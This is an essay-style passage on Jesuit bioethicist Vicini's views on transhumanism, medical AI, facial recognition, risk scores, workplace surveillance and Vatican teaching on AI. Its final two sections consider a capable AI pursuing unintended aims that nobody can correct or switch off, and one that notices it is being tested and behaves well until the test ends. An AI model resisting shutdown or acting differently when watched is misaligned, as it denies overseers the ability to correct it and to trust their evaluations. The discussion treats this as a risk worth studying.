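Vicini and Brazal take much of their account of transhumanism from theologians and scholars of religion. They mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a founder of the World Transhumanist Association and as an editor, but don't discuss his arguments. The most relevant of these is in his *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), which replies to critics such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama who think enhancement threatens human dignity.

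Bostrom separates two fears. The first is that becoming posthuman would degrade the person who did it. Bostrom answers that cancer and dementia are also natural, so a trait is not worth keeping just because it is natural. A hunter-gatherer might already see modern city dwellers as posthuman, and they don't seem to have lost their dignity. The second fear is that posthumans would threaten everyone else. Bostrom answers that societies have extended full moral status to groups they used to exclude, and that laws already protect people from others who are stronger or cleverer.

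The paper also distinguishes dignity as a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect from dignity as a kind of nobility or excellence that people have to different degrees. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses. He wants enhancements to be widely available and individuals to be largely free to choose for themselves.

In *Should Posthuman Be (Human)-Enhancement Based*, Balistreri accepts that creating posthumans has nothing to do with therapy, but argues that anyone who approves of biotechnology for treating illness should be all the more willing to accept its use for enhancement, or even see it as mandatory. Vicini and Brazal answer the claim that enhancement is a duty by citing the ethicist Tom Koch, who says that adequate food, housing and universal medical care would do more for human potential than any microchip. This is a good reply as long as billions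 of people lack these things, but it shows only that these needs should be met first, not that enhancement is wrong.

Vicini is closer to Bostrom on dignity than the tone of the 2015 article suggests. If illness and poverty can't take away a person's dignity, a better memory probably can't either. Vicini and Brazal insist on the "fundamental unity" of cyborgs with the rest of humankind. Vicini and Bostrom still disagree about where dignity comes from, since Vicini's tradition traces it to God.

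### Would equal access be enough?

Vicini and Brazal conclude that current transhumanist and posthumanist proposals seem unsuitable and "ethically inappropriate" for any present or future bioethical problem in health. Their arguments don't support a verdict that broad. For example, it is hard to say, on the reasons given in the article, what would be wrong with taking a safe, cheap pill that permanently improved memory and that governments gave to anyone who wanted it. Vicini and Brazal worry that only some people will have access to enhancement, but everyone would have access to this pill. It would cost too little to take much money away from food or housing. People who took it would keep their bodies, and public regulators would have tested it, so nobody would be trusting technology blindly or acting without accountability.

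Vicini's idea of health leaves room for disability, which suggests a better objection. Once nearly everyone had taken the pill, schools and employers would expect the memory it provides. Anyone who refused it, or for whom it didn't work, would begin to seem impaired, much as a carrier who declines surgery can begin to seem irresponsible. Free access could increase the pressure to take it.

But mass schooling did something similar to people who couldn't read, and hardly anyone thinks schools were a mistake. People usually conclude that societies owe extra help to those who struggle to read. Vicini's idea of solidarity would support the same duty towards people without the pill. This gives governments a reason to control how an enhancement spreads, but not to forbid people from improving their memory.

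Much longer lives would be harder to share fairly, because people who no longer died of old age would go on using land, energy and housing that later generations also need. Equal access among people alive today would not solve this problem of distribution between generations. Vicini wrote a short piece in 2019 on how human augmentation would affect sustainability.

Uploading is the one case where Vicini and Brazal object to the technology itself. If they are right that a person cannot exist apart from a body, giving everyone access would not help, because nobody would survive the procedure. They defend this view mainly by appealing to Christian belief about Christ's body, so a secular reader would need another argument, such as the puzzle about copies.

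## How does Vicini apply the framework to artificial intelligence?

Vicini came to artificial intelligence (AI) through medicine. In February 2020 he spoke to Boston College's bioethics society about the challenges AI raises, and later that year he published "Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare", a 13-page article in the theology journal *Asian Horizons*. Vicini's own list of publications and lectures also includes talks to two computer science classes, one of them on analysing medical images. In 2022 he shifted his focus from patients to people whom police, courts and employers monitor and classify.

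### Software in the clinic

Medical AI usually learns from the records of past patients, so it can pick up old injustices along with useful patterns. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described an example in *Science* in 2019, though it isn't one of Vicini's. American health systems used software to choose which patients should get extra help from nurses. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised their share of the places for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

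Informed consent doesn't help here, because a patient can agree to every treatment her doctor offers and never find out that a program left her off a list. By Vicini's standards, this is a failure of social justice. It resembles the housing problem at Boston Medical Center, where the cause of people's illness also lay outside the consulting room.

Vicini published an article with Monica O'Reilly-Jacob and Ashley Duggan in 2022 on telehealth, which is medical care by phone or video. The four concerns listed in its subtitle are access, inequity, trust and overuse. A video visit saves a rural patient a long drive but does little for someone with no broadband or private room, so telehealth can improve access for most people and still increase inequity. Trust may suffer when doctor and patient have never met. Vicini has also worked on a series of studies about trust in the reflective writing of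 young family doctors.

Overuse is the concern that best fits the common good. A doctor who can't examine a child's ear over video may prescribe an antibiotic to be safe, and every unnecessary course helps resistant bacteria spread. Neither the doctor nor the parent has done anything very wrong, but everyone ends up with less effective antibiotics. Solidarity is a reason for clinics to keep enough in-person appointments for people who can't use video.

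### Faces, risk scores and monitored work

Vicini's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Control* (2022), published in the Journal of Moral Theology's special issue *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the use of AI in facial recognition, the justice system and the workplace. It combines Foucault's idea of biopower, Catholic social teaching, and a contrast between an "ethic of control" and an "ethic of risk". This section applies his standards to each of the three uses through well-known examples, but the examples and verdicts are a reconstruction from his other writings.

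Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. A phone compares its owner's face with a single stored list, but police compare a suspect's face with millions, which makes errors much more likely. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search through ten million photographs will return about 100 innocent people as matches. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many of them falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

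Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in 2020 after a false software match. Church Life Journal's *The Application of Bernard Lonergan's Cognitional Structure in Ethical AI* quotes him asking how to explain to them that "a computer got it wrong, but the police listened to it anyway". Software will sometimes make mistakes, but the officers offended against Williams's dignity by handcuffing him because of its answer without first checking where he had been.

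More accurate facial recognition would have spared Williams, but if cameras could reliably name everyone at a demonstration, some people would stay at home. Being able to walk through a city without the state knowing is a common good, like immunity in a population, because everyone loses it together. So a campaign against facial recognition that relies only on error rates will lose most of its force once errors are rare.

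The best-known tools in the justice system are risk scores. A program called COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. American judges have used such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

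Dignity is at stake even when a score is statistically sound, because the score describes how people with similar answers behaved, and the person being sentenced may behave differently. But judges also generalise, and an auditor can check a program's record more easily than a judge's hunches. Other Catholics draw a firmer line. According to a statement in Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, depriving a person of liberty "must remain a human burden". That requirement is right but insufficient, because a judge who signs whatever the program recommends would formally satisfy it.

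Employers use AI to screen applicants, assign tasks and measure how fast people work. At the end of 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon's warehouse company in France over handheld scanners that recorded, among other things, pauses of one to ten minutes. In 2019 Vicini and another Jesuit had written about the dignity of work in an article on human trafficking. Catholic social teaching began with the conditions of industrial workers, and John Paul II argued in 1981 that work exists for the person who does it. A warehouse that counts a trip to the toilet as lost time seems to treat the worker as existing for the work. Some monitoring protects workers, such as a device that stops a lorry driver from driving too long. It matters who sees the data, and whether a worker can challenge what the employer concludes from it.

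Vicini published the article in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the law on all three uses has changed since. The European Union's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, apart from listed exceptions such as a search for a missing child. Nobody may use a personality profile alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and employers may not use software to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act treats most hiring software and much police and court software as high risk, and allows it under conditions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those conditions until December 2027. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

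### The ethic of control

The three cases closely fit Foucault's description of biopower. Cameras measure faces, courts classify defendants, and warehouses manage workers' bodies minute by minute, until the workers hurry simply because the scanner is running.

The other pair of ideas contrasts an ethic of control, which equates responsible action with guaranteeing the outcome, with an ethic of risk, which accepts acting responsibly with others when nobody can guarantee success. The terms are best known from *A Feminist Ethic of Risk* (1990) by the American theologian Sharon Welch, and the shared vocabulary suggests that Vicini took them from there. Welch, writing about nuclear weapons, thought that comfortable, powerful people imagine safety as complete control over their enemies and give up on a problem when they can't have that control. She found a better model in novels by African American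 women, in which characters resist injustice together without expecting to win in their lifetimes.

In 2015, Vicini and Brazal criticised an "ethics of control" in which individuals treat their bodies as theirs to redesign and answer to nobody. In the 2022 cases, institutions control other people's bodies. A police chief who thinks he must prevent every crime will want every camera he can get. Under an ethic of risk, a city would accept that it can't prevent every crime, and might spend the money for cameras on housing or youth work without knowing how well either would work.

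A serious difficulty is that Welch's idea assumes people take risks together, so it can't justify a judge or a city taking risks with somebody else's safety. Suppose a judge disregards a high risk score, and the man she releases attacks his former partner. The woman could fairly object that she never agreed to that risk. Solidarity helps a little, because the people who suffer most from crime are often as poor as the people police watch most. A city that followed Vicini's standards would have to hear from both groups before deciding anything about cameras or scores.

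### Work with other theologians

Much of Vicini's later work on AI is collective, so its views are those of a group. In the same special issue, *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (Green, Gaudet and colleagues, 2022) is a conversation among eleven scholars, including Vicini, on what AI means for beliefs about the mind, the body and the image of God. Several of them also belonged to a research group that the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture had invited to study AI. Pope Francis had been raising the subject with senior officials since around 2018, according to *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI* (Straus, 2026).

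Vicini is one of sixteen contributing authors, alongside four lead authors, of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first book by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture. The book has chapters on the human person and on Catholic social teaching. In the foreword, Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, writes that decisions about regulating AI cannot belong only to technology companies and politicians.

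One chapter title describes consciousness as a "sine qua non" of relationality and intelligence, meaning that neither can exist without it. This matters for Vicini's own idea of care "in a relational key". If relationships alone made someone a person, a lonely man might make a chatbot a person by talking to it every evening. The group's condition rules this out for any program that feels nothing, however attentive its replies. But the condition also seems to threaten the standing of Vicini's unconscious patients as persons, since they can't take part in a relationship either. Vicini's tradition avoids this problem by keeping dignity separate from both consciousness and relationships, so the chapter's claim can be true without making an unconscious patient worth any less.

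Vicini also contributed to the second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, which examines how AI affects people's power to act. The introduction describes both the many people AI helps, such as blind readers who use text-to-speech apps, and travellers stuck in loops with an airline chatbot when a human employee could quickly solve the problem. Tighe's preface distinguishes "freedom from" interference from "freedom for" a good purpose. An app that writes a student's essays leaves her free in the first sense, but she may never learn to work out what she thinks. This goes beyond the 2022 cases because nobody is forcing or watching her, and she may be delighted with the app.

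Vicini brought the same concern to universities in a July 2023 keynote in Milan, "AI and Catholic Universities: Striving for Formation and for the Common Good", listed in the programme for Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore's *The Future of Catholic Universities in the AI Age* (2023). "Formation" is the Catholic term for education that shapes character as well as knowledge. Watkins (2023), in *Catholic universities push for ethical embrace of AI*, reported that more than 80 professors and researchers from eight universities took part and developed a five-year strategy for teaching and for research on AI's social impact. *La Civiltà Cattolica* accepted an article by Vicini on the subject that year.

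### Two Vatican documents

In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence addressed to anyone who believes that technology should serve the human person and the common good. It first examines how human intelligence differs from AI and then offers ethical guidelines, whereas Vicini's 2022 article is organised around uses of the technology. The two texts overlap most on work, where *Antiqua et nova* warns that AI can deskill workers and subject them to automated surveillance.

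Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, followed in May 2026. An encyclical, a formal letter from a pope, carries more authority than a departmental note. In an article in SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Giovanni Tridente took the subtitle, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, as a sign that the pope was concerned more with people than with regulating technology. In Comment's *Technocracy and Encounter*, Brian Patrick Green, an editor of the research group's second book, discusses the letter's principles, including human dignity and solidarity, and how AI can help vulnerable people in medicine. Catholic Review's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and AI* suggests that Catholics ask how their use of AI affects human dignity and the common good.

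Those are Vicini's two main standards, but the overlap is not evidence that he influenced the pope. Both men took them from Catholic social teaching, as any Catholic author probably would. The documented influence runs the other way, since Tighe writes that the 2025 book, to which Vicini contributed, follows *Antiqua et nova*.

### Do the principles choose a policy?

People who share all four of Vicini's standards can still disagree about what a government should do. The dispute over COMPAS is a hard case because both sides were right about the measure they used. The company behind COMPAS replied to ProPublica that its scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants, since a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

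In a hypothetical example, 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, as will 200 of the 1,000 in a second group. A program labels some defendants high risk. In each group, it identifies 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct. In the first group it labels 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 don't. In the second it labels 200, of whom 120 reoffend and 80 don't. The program therefore wrongly labels 40% of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended (200 of 500), but only 10% of those in the second (80 of 800). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that no imperfect program can equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

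A court therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, and "social justice" doesn't settle that choice. Neither does solidarity with the worst off, who include both poor defendants whom judges wrongly keep in jail and poor victims of people whom judges wrongly release.

The standards are more useful before the choice is made, when they can prompt a court to ask why the rates differ. Part of the answer may be that police patrol some districts more heavily and so make more arrests there. The standards also draw attention to options that a debate about scores leaves out, such as treatment for addiction or text messages that remind defendants of their court date. Somebody still has to choose, and Catholic ethics has long left such choices to prudence, the virtue of judging well in particular circumstances. That is reasonable, provided that nobody presents the principles as if they were already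 a policy.

Readers of the Vatican's note have found the same gap. Santa Clara University's *Antiqua et nova*, a commentary on the note, supports its call for governance at every level of society but criticizes it for never addressing the global regulation of AI, even in its section on warfare. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to facial recognition. A city can forbid its own police to use a face database, but it can't stop a company abroad from building one from its residents' holiday photographs.

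### What if nobody is in control?

In all three of Vicini's 2022 cases, an institution has too much control over other people. Many AI researchers worry about a different danger, that a very capable system might pursue aims its developers never intended and that nobody could correct it or switch it off. AI agents make this easier to imagine, because a user gives an agent a broad goal and the agent works out how to reach it. An ethic focused on surveillance and inequality may offer little guidance about such a system, because telling its owner to share power more fairly would not help once nobody can control it.

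Vicini and Brazal mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI in 2015, when they described the "singularity", but they were criticizing the transhumanist hope for it. The titles of his AI articles and lectures up to 2023 refer to health care, society, social control and universities, but not to loss of control. The research group's second book has a chapter on whether an AI can have true agency and another on future possibilities, but these are collective work. The Vatican went further in a 2025 note, where it discussed researchers' fear of an "existential risk" to humanity in connection with autonomous weapons and said the danger demands serious attention.

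Welch's argument for an ethic of risk, which Vicini prefers, is helpful here, although it might seem to count against requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. Such proof would be close to a guarantee. Welch criticized the belief that a country could make itself safe by building ever more powerful weapons and keeping command of them. A company that races to build a dangerous system because it trusts only itself to control it reasons in much the same way. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it, just as the woman in the bail example had not.

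An older article by Vicini comes closer to the problem. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Many scientists feared an accidental release, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. Vicini wrote about the case in 2012 in the French Jesuit journal *Études*, under a title that refers to "questions, pauses, and limits". Applied to such research, his standards give strong reasons for caution, because an escaped virus would spread to people who had no say in the experiment and would kill the most people in countries with the weakest hospitals.

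The same reasons would support a pause in building AI that its developers could not reliably control, but they don't show when it would be safe to start again. Virologists at least know what a laboratory has to contain, and a virus can't detect a safety inspection, whereas a capable AI system might notice that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended.
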